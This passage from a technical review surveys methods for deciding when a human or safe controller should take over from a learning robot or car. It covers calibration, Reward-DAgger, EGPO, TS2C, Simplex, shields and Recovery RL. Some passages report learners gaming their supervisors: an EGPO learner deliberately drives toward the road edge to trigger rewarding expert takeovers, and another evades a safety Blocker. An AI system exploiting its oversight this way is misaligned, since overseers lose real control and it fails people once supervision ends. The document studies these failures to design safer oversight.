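It can therefore be better to call early on weak evidence than late on strong evidence. Suppose each takeover counts as a loss of 2, each failure counts as a loss of 100, and 50 of 1,000 episodes would fail without intervention. A gate that calls before it can distinguish these episodes from the rest has to call in all 1,000. The takeovers add a loss of 2,000 but prevent 45 failures, which reduces the total loss by 2,500. A gate that waits until it is never wrong makes only 50 calls, but each has only a 30% chance of rescue. It prevents 15 failures and reduces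 the total loss by 1,400. If only 0.5% of episodes would fail, the early gate adds a loss of 2,000 to prevent a loss of 450, so waiting is better.

The rule requires a probability of failure, and most warning signals are not probabilities. An ensemble variance of 11.6 cannot be used in the formula until someone has measured how often the learner fails at that variance. The cost of a takeover can also be lower during training than afterwards, because the learner can use the resulting corrections.

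### Counting missed failures and false alarms

Suppose a gate fires in 96% of the episodes that would fail and stays silent in 96% of those that would succeed. The number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed failures over 1,000 episodes depends heavily on how often the learner fails.

| | 5% of episodes would fail | 0.5% would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 48 of 50 | About 5 of 5 |
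| False alarms | 38 | About 40 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 56% | 11% |

Both columns describe the same gate. Training aims to make failures rarer, so as the learner improves, a fixed gate's figures will tend to shift from those in the left column towards those in the right.

With the costs above, the alarms in the right-hand column are still worth answering, because 11% is well above 2.2%. They stop being worth answering only when fewer than about one episode in 1,000 would fail. However, a supervisor who finds that nearly nine in ten alarms are false may start to respond slowly or not at all, which lowers the chance of rescue.

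Ordinary accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If 0.5% of episodes fail, a gate that never fires is 99.5% accurate. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. The gate that never fires has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the gate in the table has 96% in both columns.

Balanced accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, even when one costs more than the other. The two invented gates below both score 95%. Their costs are totals over 1,000 episodes and include takeovers, missed failures and unsuccessful rescues.

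| Gate | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Cost if 5% would fail | Cost if 0.5% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 90% | 790 | 259 |
| Sparing | 90% | 100% | 1,040 | 104 |

As failures become rare, the better choice shifts from the cautious gate to the one that intervenes less often. Choosing between them requires knowing the two error rates separately, how often failures occur, and how bad each kind of error is.

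Balanced accuracy also does not measure timing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as caught if the detector gives a warning at any point in the failed episode. An alarm therefore counts as correct even if it sounds after a cup has smashed, or by chance before anything has gone wrong.

Detection time, the moment of the first alarm in a failed episode, adds some of the missing information but can be misleading on its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can get a low detection time by firing on very few episodes, or by firing immediately on all of them. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a stricter test. It marks when each failure begins and, if the robot recovers, when it returns to normal, then checks the alarm at every moment. This measures delay directly but requires someone to label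 the recordings.

All these measures require episodes in which nobody takes over. Once the expert has control, no one can observe whether the learner would have failed, so records from a working gate do not show which of its alarms were false.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that gives a known error rate. It needs no assumption about how the warning scores are distributed. An engineer who wants false alarms in at most 10% of successful episodes could proceed like this:

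1. Run the learner and collect 19 successful episodes that played no part in training the gate.
2. Record the highest warning score in each episode.
3. Sort the 19 scores and use the 18th smallest as the threshold.
4. In new episodes, fire the first time the score exceeds the threshold.

The highest score of a new successful episode under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions relative to the old episodes' highest scores. Two of these positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%.

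The method uses the highest score in each episode because a gate can raise a false alarm at any step. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent, about 26% of 300-step episodes would contain one.

The choice of position in the sorted list includes a small correction for sample size. Without it, the 90th percentile of 20 episodes is the 18th smallest score, and three of the 21 possible positions for a new score lie above that, so the false alarm rate is about 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction, so it describes its error level as approximate.

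A threshold can also vary over the course of an episode. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested thresholds that compared each score with scores from the same time step in earlier runs. These thresholds were better at detecting events such as a failed grasp, but they raised more false alarms when the robot did parts of the task in a different order or at a different pace. No type of threshold was best for every warning signal. The paper also argues that conformal thresholds are conservative, which makes them better at detecting a failure under way than at predicting one.

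Calibrating on successes controls false alarms but does not limit missed failures. To limit those, the engineer has to calibrate on failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this for a driver warning system and a robot grasping task, using a simulator, in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They needed as few as 1/ε examples to guarantee that at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations would occur without an alert.

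Having few failures to calibrate on limits how strict the guarantee can be. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrated a warning system for a quadcopter on 25 unsafe flights. Even if the threshold is low enough to catch all 25, a new unsafe flight has a 1 in 26 chance of scoring lower than all of them, so the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 3.8%. A guarantee of 1% would require 99 failures. Collecting that many is impractical with a real car and gets harder as the learner improves.

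The guarantees of conformal calibration hold only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so one unlucky set of calibration episodes can give a worse threshold. Calibration also does not make a poor signal informative. It can limit missed failures to 5% even if the warning score is random noise, but the gate will then fire in at least 95% of successful episodes too. A limit on missed failures does not guarantee that alarms will come early enough for a rescue.

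### Why the guarantee weakens as the learner changes

The argument about positions in a sorted list requires exchangeability: the old and new episodes could swap places without changing the probabilities. Retraining the learner breaks this condition because the new policy visits different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is therefore valid only for that policy.

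Calibration can also become circular, because changing a policy can make its calibration data out of date. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who reacts to how a car drives, so that changing the car's policy changes the pedestrian's behaviour. If the policy depends on the calibration, recalibrating on new data then changes the policy again.

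The possible error depends on how much the data has changed. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds this error using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between the old and new scores is 0.05, a 10% false alarm rate may fall, stay the same, or rise to at most 15%. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the distributions, so an engineer usually cannot tell how much of the guarantee still holds.

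Recalibrating after every update solves the problem but requires more episodes. Another option is to limit the update. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses calibration to determine how far a new policy may depart from one already acceptably safe, so the guarantee also applies to the new policy. This works because the change in how the agent chooses actions is known exactly, but it does not cover changes in the situations the agent encounters.

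Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adjust the calibration while the robot is working. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the learner's proposed action that should contain the expert's action 90% of the time. After each action the expert supplies, the margin on either side changes as follows:

new margin = old margin + (step size ÷ probability of seeing the expert's action) × (miss − 0.1)

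Here *miss* is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.01 and a 20% chance of seeing the expert's action, a miss widens the margin by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the margin settles where about 10% of actions fall outside the interval. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

In a simulated task, the robot had to move a cup to the expert's preferred place. When the expert switched to a different place, ConformalDAgger raised the share of the task under the expert's control from about 20% to 60%, compared with about 30% under EnsembleDAgger, and the learner adapted faster. The expert's share was even higher under LazyDAgger. When the robot's starting position changed instead, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the older gates, so its advantage was specific to a change in the expert.

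The guarantee concerns coverage of the expert's actions, not failures, and Zhao and colleagues still chose by hand the width at which the robot asks for help. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the long-run average, whereas a robot's task is short. The update also requires the probability that a person will intervene, which they fixed at 20% in these tests, but real supervisors intervene more when something looks wrong. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies a similar gap in two later methods. One guarantees only long-run average coverage, and the other guarantees that repeated calibration will converge but not that each updated policy is covered before then.

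### Reward-DAgger

*Reward-DAgger* avoids recalibration by using a signal that does not depend on the learner's internals. Robometer-4B, a general-purpose reward model, uses the camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block", to estimate how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık use this estimate only to decide when to call for help. The learner trains on the expert's corrections, so training does not reward it for inflating the estimate.

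Two tests run on the estimates, and the gate fires if either detects a problem:

- **Sharp drop.** Over the last 75 estimates, progress falls almost continuously and is now at least 0.05 below its highest point. This happens when an object slips from the gripper.
- **Plateau.** Over the last 225 estimates, progress shows no upward trend. This happens when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

Both tests measure the trend with Spearman correlation, which compares the estimates' ranking by value with their order in time. It is +1 if every estimate is higher than the last and −1 if every estimate is lower. The drop test requires a correlation below −0.9, and the plateau test requires one below 0. Spearman correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a fall from 0.500 to 0.496 in four equal steps gives −1, as does a fall from 0.50 to 0.10. The minimum drop of 0.05 prevents the gate from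 firing at such small changes.

#### Accuracy and delay

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the *Reward-DAgger* gate on four simulated tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of long household manipulation tasks. They compared many settings of each gate on 150 episodes per task. The best setting of *Reward-DAgger* reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96% on every task, higher than any of the five other gates, which included ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. They chose tasks on which the learner both succeeded and failed fairly often. If the learner rarely failed, false alarms would make up a larger share of the gate's calls for help.

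The gate fired later when its accuracy was higher. At a balanced accuracy of 80%, it fired on average 18 to 22% of the way through the maximum episode length, depending on the task, compared with 30 to 45% at a balanced accuracy of 95%. These averages cover only failed episodes and count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end, so a gate that catches only a few easy failures does not get an early average. However, nobody marked when each failure began, so the averages do not measure the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm.

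The full gate, which uses both tests, fired earliest or tied for earliest in 11 of 16 combinations of task and required accuracy. The drop test alone never reached 95% accuracy on three of the four tasks, and the plateau test alone usually fired later than the full gate. A different reward model gave similar results on two tasks, so the method does not seem to depend on a particular one.

#### Transfer to other tasks

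Settings chosen on a single task did not transfer reliably. On other tasks, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to trade for speed. Settings chosen on three tasks together transferred much better. In the version that Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık examined most closely, average accuracy on the remaining task was unchanged, and alarms came about 7% later than with settings chosen for that task.

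The choice of tasks still mattered. Settings chosen on four tasks lost 1.3 points on one new task and gained 0.4 on another. When the researchers left out one of the four, the loss on the first new task reached 11 points. An engineer therefore needs a varied set of tasks for choosing the settings, and some labelled failures from a new task to check them.

#### Return on human effort

To measure how well a gate uses the expert's time, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık report the return on human effort:

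return = success rate with the expert available ÷ (1 + share of episodes with a takeover)

If the learner and expert together succeed in 18 of 20 episodes and the expert takes over in 8, the return is 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.64. A learner that always succeeds alone scores 1.

This formula fixes how much a failure counts relative to an intervention. A team that always succeeds but needs a takeover in every episode scores 0.5, and so does a learner that never calls for help and fails half the time. With the costs from the start of this section, the team's cost would be 2 per episode and the learner's would be 50. The measure suits tasks like stacking blocks, where a failure is about as bad as an intervention, but not tasks where failures are dangerous.

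#### Four tasks on a real robot

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık then used the same settings as in simulation on a real robot arm with a large pretrained policy. The robot had to stack a block, put a marker in a cup, move a slice of bread from a toaster to a bowl, and take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket. After each call, a person finished the episode by remote control. The table shows how often the policy succeeded by itself before training and after two rounds, with the return on human effort after two rounds in brackets.

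| Task | Before | *Reward-DAgger* | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 65% | 80% (0.64) | 55% (0.51) | 70% (0.60) |
| Marker | 20% | 40% (0.59) | 25% (0.42) | 40% (0.48) |
| Bread | 35% | 45% (0.65) | 50% (0.53) | 30% (0.53) |
| Basket | 75% | 90% (0.77) | 80% (0.56) | 80% (0.77) |

Each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, so one extra success changes it by 5 percentage points. Over the four tasks, *Reward-DAgger*'s policies succeeded 51 times in 80, compared with 44 for Diff-DAgger, 42 for ThriftyDAgger and 39 before training. Chance could plausibly account for the gaps between the three methods. The returns are also partly hypothetical, because the researchers counted a situation as a success if a person judged that the expert could still have rescued it when the gate fired.

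The clearest practical advantage of the gate in *Reward-DAgger* is that it needs no new calibration. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık left three other gates out of the real-robot tests because those gates needed fresh episodes after every update, and calibrating them on only 20 episodes was too unstable. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger also often interrupted successful attempts, while *Reward-DAgger* rarely did.

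The main limitation of the plateau test is that it reacts only after trouble shows. A robot may miss a grasp repeatedly for several seconds before the test fires. This does little harm when the object is a block, because the chance of rescue stays high. But when a car leaves its lane or a robot drops a glass, it may be too late for any rescue by the time measured progress falls.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

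Learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied what an agent can guarantee when some mistakes are permanent. At each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers.

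One measure of success is the product of the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A low average risk is not enough, because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.01% risk per step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of survival to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

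#### Why asking rarely is unsafe in general

Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, using it for a similar input adds risk of at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two inputs. They call this assumption local generalisation.

They first show that, even with this assumption, if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

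The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly dangerous, and learning which is which in one section gives no information about the others. Local generalisation still holds, because the danger is small and fades to nothing at the borders between sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. At least 9,000 sections get no question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If each adds an average risk of 0.0025%, the agent's chance of survival is about 0.001%.

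#### What makes a guarantee possible

Plaut and colleagues get a guarantee by also requiring the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some of these classes, the inputs must be spread out instead of concentrated on a few points chosen to cause errors.

The agent then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It uses these weights to propose an action.
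2. It looks for the most similar stored input for which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that input is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights accurate.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If the agent makes 200 mistakes and each adds at most 0.005% to the risk, together they add at most 1%. Over longer runs, the agent uses a stricter similarity test, and the total added risk falls towards zero.

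This result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, which an agent could achieve without doing anything useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend it to agents that must also earn a reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so early mistakes that permanently reduce the available reward count against the agent even if it acts well afterward. They prove that the average shortfall per step also approaches zero.

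#### Why the assumptions matter

The bounds say little about complex environments. Their dependence on the number of dimensions, *n*, needed to describe a situation comes from this term:

number of questions ≈ (number of steps)^((2*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 2))

If we ignore constants and smaller factors, an agent in a one-dimensional world would ask for help on about 3% of a million steps. With ten dimensions, it would ask on about 53%, and the share would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. These are upper limits, and an agent that starts with recorded demonstrations might need to ask far less often, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

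The similarity test must also be perfect. It is in effect a novelty gate, like those based on ensemble variance, and the theory gives conditions under which such a gate is safe. The barely visible kerb violates those conditions, because two camera images can be almost identical even though the car needs to steer away in only one of them. Local generalisation would hold only if the agent's description of the scene placed the two far apart, which is impossible if the camera cannot detect the kerb.

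The mentor in the theory answers instantly, before the agent acts, whereas a real supervisor needs time to take over. The guarantee is also only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents an earlier model of exploration guided by a mentor. In that model, the mentor need not be close to optimal, but people must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. The mentor could be a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing program that is safe but mediocre.

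## Expert policies and safe controllers as the fallback

A program that takes over from a learner can react within one time step, but it can only rescue the learner from situations it can handle. Some schemes use an expert policy that can finish the task, while others use a simple controller that can only keep the system out of danger but may be easier to prove safe.

### EGPO

Expert Guided Policy Optimization, or EGPO, gives the driving instructor's role to a trained policy. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, tested it in the MetaDrive simulator. It works like this:

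1. Reinforcement learning trains the expert in advance. Peng and colleagues' expert completed 86% of its test drives.
2. At each time step, the learner proposes a steering and acceleration command.
3. The gate looks up how probable this command would be under the expert's own policy. If the value is at least η, the confidence level, the car executes the learner's command.
4. If the value is lower, the expert takes over, and the car executes a command drawn from the expert's policy instead.
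5. Reinforcement learning updates the learner from every step, whoever was in control. In takeover steps, an extra term raises the estimated value of the expert's commands and lowers that of the commands the learner would choose.
6. Each step under the expert's control counts as a cost of 1. The learner has to earn reward while keeping this cost under a limit, which was 20 per episode.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the value in step 3 is a probability density (probability per unit of range) and can be greater than 1. Like SafeDAgger's gate, this one responds to disagreement with the expert, but it tolerates more disagreement where the expert's policy spreads its probability over many commands. The gate has no separate test for handback, so the learner regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable command.

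The weight λ determines how strongly takeovers count against the reward. It depends on how far the average number of takeover steps exceeds 20, how long the excess has lasted and how quickly it is changing. The first factor adds 5 for each step above 20, so an average of 30 takeover steps adds 50.

After about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, the learner completed 85% of test drives by itself, a higher rate than the imitation methods in the same comparison. Its safety cost was also lower than the expert's, at 0.56 per drive against 1.26.

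### The bound on training risk

Peng and colleagues give an upper limit on the risk while the learner and expert share control:

risk ≤ ε ÷ (1 − γ) × [1 + 1 ÷ η + γ*K* ÷ (1 − γ)]

- Risk is the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps counting for less.
- ε is the highest probability, in any state, that the expert's own action is unsafe.
- γ is the discount factor. An unsafe step that happens *t* steps from now counts as γ to the power *t*.
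- η is the confidence level.
- *K* is the size of the set of actions that the gate accepts, in the state where this set is largest.

Suppose the expert fails once in 10,000 steps, so ε is 0.0001. The discount factor is 0.99, the confidence level is 0.05 and *K* is 1.

- The first part is 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01, which is also the limit for the expert driving alone.
- The part in brackets is 1 + 20 + 99 = 120.
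- The limit on the shared risk is 0.01 × 120 = 1.2.

The 1.2 is a discounted count of unsafe steps, not a probability. If every step were unsafe, the count would be 100, so the formula limits unsafe steps to 1.2% of the discounted total, compared with 0.01% for the expert. This rules out a learner that is constantly in danger, but it allows a crash in every episode. If an episode ends at the first crash, the count can never exceed 1, so it always stays below the limit of 1.2. Lowering the shared limit to 0.01 would require an expert that fails at most once in 1.2 million steps.

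The expert in the experiments was much less reliable than that. Its safety cost was 1.26 per drive, and a drive lasted at most 1,500 steps. If each unit of cost counts as one unsafe step, the expert failed in at least 0.08% of steps, and the formula would give a limit of about 10. The safety cost during training was close to zero, so the evidence for EGPO's safety comes from the simulator rather than the formula.

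The proof also has a gap, because it treats the learner's density as if it were never above 1. With the values above, unsafe actions can make up an area of up to ε ÷ η = 0.002 within the set that the gate accepts, so under this assumption the learner would have at most a 0.2% chance of choosing one. But a trained policy may concentrate nearly all its probability on a narrow range of commands, where its density is far above 1. If that range fell inside the unsafe area, every step could be unsafe without triggering a takeover. The Road Runner learner got past its Blocker in a similar way, by settling on behaviour that the gate wrongly allowed.

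The formula also requires the expert to be nearly safe in every state, including states that only a bad driver would reach, but no expert can save a car one metre from a wall at full speed. EGPO's gate checks one action at a time, so a series of individually acceptable actions could still lead to a state where any takeover is too late.

### What each part of EGPO contributes

Peng and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and tested the resulting learners without the expert.

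| Version | Success in test drives | Safety cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Full EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Gate based on a distance rule | 57% | 0.91 |
| No cost for takeovers | 0% | 1.00 |
| Simpler adjustment of λ | 67% | 0.59 |
| No extra term for takeover steps | 80% | 0.43 |
| No reward from the environment | 79% | 0.43 |

The distance rule triggered a takeover whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Peng and colleagues argue that it is hard to write rules for every dangerous situation. They tested only one rule, and a different one might work better. Distance alone is a crude measure of risk, because a car may safely pass close to a parked vehicle but may already be in danger 30 metres behind a stationary one.

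Without a penalty for takeovers, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road. During training this made the expert take over, and the expert's good driving earned a high reward, so the learner had little incentive to drive well itself. In the tests no expert stepped in, and every drive ended with the car off the road.

The last row of the table shows that an agent can learn a great deal from takeovers alone. The agent in that row received no reward for progress or for reaching the destination, and was trained only to avoid takeovers.

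Raising the confidence level above 0.05 made the gate stricter, and success fell because the learner had less freedom to explore. At a level of zero, the expert never takes over and EGPO becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

In two further runs, Peng and colleagues used weaker experts, taken from earlier stages of the main expert's training, that completed 60% and 30% of test drives. The weaker the expert, the higher the safety cost during training and the lower the learner's final reward. The team suggests that a partly trained policy intervenes erratically and so disrupts the learner's exploration.

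In a small trial on a single map, a person replaced the trained expert and took over by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. The learner reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, with a total safety cost of 6.14 during training. A reinforcement learner with a limit on its safety cost but no supervisor needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a total safety cost of 452.5, about six times as much per step as the supervised learner.

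### TS2C and imperfect experts

A gate based on agreement keeps the learner driving like the expert, even where the expert drives poorly. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle, where the learner starts to overtake but the expert prefers to follow. An agreement gate returns control to the expert each time, so the learner never overtakes and never finds out that overtaking works.

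Agreement also depends on how random the expert's policy is. Suppose the expert usually drives straight ahead and the learner proposes a steering command of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the expert's commands follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the density at the learner's command is about 1.2, well above a confidence level of 0.05. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the density is about 0.003, and the expert takes over even though the command is no more dangerous. Xue and colleagues found that EGPO did very badly with an expert whose policy was less random, which they attribute to excessive takeovers.

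Their own method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares estimated rewards instead. The expert takes over if

*V* − *Q* > 1.2

*V* is the expected total reward if the expert drives from now on. *Q* is the expected total reward if the learner takes its action first and the expert drives after that. Suppose *V* is 60 while the car follows a slow vehicle. If the road is clear and the learner wants to pull out slightly, *Q* may be 59.5, so the learner stays in control even though the expert would not have pulled out. If another car is alongside, *Q* might be 35, and the expert takes over.

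*Q* is useful for safety because it accounts for the expert's ability to recover. If the learner's next action would put the car somewhere the expert cannot rescue it from, *Q* should fall before the car gets there. This only works if the estimate is accurate. TS2C trains ten value networks on 50,000 steps of the expert's driving, with random noise added to the expert's commands to produce a wider range of states. The expert also takes over if the variance of the networks' estimates is above 2.5. As with any ensemble, the estimates can still be close to one another but wrong.

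The theory guarantees that the learner and expert together earn at least

expert's total reward − threshold ÷ (1 − γ)

With a threshold of 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference could be as large as 120, because the learner may lose up to 1.2 at each step without triggering a takeover. Like AGSA's guarantee, this one can be uninformative, as it is here if each step's reward is between 0 and 1. But it sets no upper limit on the learner's performance, so the learner can outperform the expert.

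Xue and colleagues trained learners with experts of high, medium and low skill. TS2C's learners performed well with all three, while EGPO's did much worse with the medium and low experts. Takeovers soon became rare with TS2C but remained frequent with EGPO. When Xue and colleagues put an agreement gate into TS2C, its performance dropped, which suggests the gate accounts for much of the difference. EGPO did best in a simulated pendulum task where the action was a single number, perhaps because the best action there was always close to the expert's.

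A value gate needs a reward signal, and it prevents crashes only if crashes lower the reward. The method can subtract a penalty from the reward for each safety violation, but a gain in reward can then offset extra violations. The limit on violations therefore loosens as the learner and expert together earn more reward than the expert would alone.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a control design whose fallback may be much less capable than the learner. Crenshaw (2008), summarising Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller with strong evidence of safety, and a monitor that decides which one acts. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems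 and to update controllers while a system was running.

The monitor decides when to switch controllers using the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still keep the system safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the safe controller takes over if the learner's next action would move the system outside this region. This check does not require an estimate of how likely the learner is to fail.

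Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the safe controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

- The stopping distance is 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres.
- If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks.
- At constant speed, the safe controller has to take over before the car is less than 42 metres from the obstacle.

At 45 metres from the obstacle, the learner can still take any action, however poor its policy is. With a person as the fallback, the car would travel another 54 metres during an average takeover of 2.72 seconds, so the alarm would have to come at least 94 metres before the obstacle.

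The calculation depends on a correct model of the car and the road. If a wet road limits braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 80 metres. After a takeover at 42 metres, the car would still reach the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

A very cautious proof may also leave the learner little room to operate. If a car can stop within 40 metres but engineers can prove only that it stops within 60, the safe controller has to take over 20 metres earlier than necessary.

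*Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a rule for returning control to the learner and a way for the learner to improve. Each action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region becomes a training example, and reinforcement learning penalises such actions. The design assumes that both controllers have access to the full state of the system. A car that relies on a camera lacks that access, so the monitor's calculation would leave out a barely visible kerb.

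### Stopping safely

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that the safe controller typically performs "simple halt procedures" or uses classical control techniques. A controller can halt a robot without being able to do the robot's task, and halting works well for many robot arms because a motionless arm is usually harmless.

A car is safe after stopping only if it stops in a suitable place. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes to a halt in its lane, and the car behind is travelling at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car travels 30 metres further than the first. If the gap between them was 25 metres, they collide. A false alarm that makes a car stop unnecessarily can therefore cause an accident as well as a delay.

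Pulling over to the side of the road avoids some of this danger, but the fallback has to find a free space, check for other traffic and steer. It may need the same cameras and much of the same software as the learner, and so may fail for the same reasons. Pulling over also takes longer than braking, so the takeover has to come earlier. If the learner's driving has already made the hard shoulder unreachable, the car may have to stop in its lane.

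### Shields derived from formal specifications

A shield is a gate that a program calculates from a written safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this must never happen" or "once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds". Their method also requires a simple model of how the environment can respond to each action. The model can omit anything that does not affect safety, but it must include every response that could.

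The program treats control as a game against the environment. It finds all the states from which the system can obey the rule whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions guaranteed to keep the system in those states. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this with a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

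The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In three seconds, 6 litres could flow in with nothing flowing out, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out while the valve is closed. A tank holding 94 litres is in no immediate danger, but a gate that waited for an obvious warning sign would act too late.

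A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method also works with a policy that has already been trained. The learner can rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, like HIRL's Blocker, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

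If the model is correct, the takeover always comes in time, and the learner gains nothing by searching for gaps. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model.

If the environment behaves in a way the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2. The shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the total could reach 102 litres three seconds later. Camera-based systems face a similar problem because they have to translate the image into the quantities in the rule. A shield that keeps a car away from pedestrians cannot protect a pedestrian the vision system fails to detect.

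### Learned recovery policies

Recovery RL needs no such model, because both the gate and the fallback learn from data. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one policy to do the task and another to return to safety. A network called the safety critic estimates the risk of each proposed action:

risk = 1 in a state that violates the safety rule; otherwise γ × the average risk at the next step

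The recovery policy takes over when the risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold. The discount factor γ also determines how early this happens. In one version of a task where a robot had to lift a block without toppling others, γ was 0.85 and the threshold was 0.35. A violation certain to occur in six steps gives a risk of 0.85⁶, or about 0.38, which triggers a takeover. At seven steps the risk is about 0.32, so the task policy stays in control. If the violation has only a 50% chance, the recovery policy takes over at most two steps before it would occur.

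The safety critic and recovery policy first train on recorded violations and need no examples of success. For the block task, the record contained 20,000 steps, 363 of which showed a toppled object. Performance remained good with only 1,000 steps but fell with fewer. The researchers collected data for a maze by steering the agent into the walls. Causing violations on purpose is acceptable in a simulator or with cheap blocks, but not with cars and pedestrians.

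Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with methods that train one policy to be both successful and safe. They report that Recovery RL improved the ratio of successes to violations by 2 to 20 times over the next best method in simulation and by 3 times on a physical surgical robot. The task policy was trained on the actions it proposed, even when the robot executed a recovery action instead. Without this, it rarely succeeded. Unlike EGPO's expert, the recovery policy is not designed to complete the task, so the learner gains less by triggering takeovers.

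They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The ranges below cover two versions of that policy, one of which plans with a learned model of the environment.

| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 95–98% |
| Maze, position known | 83–86% |
| Maze, camera images only | 58–72% |
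| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
| Avoiding obstacles with the physical robot (one version only) | 0% |

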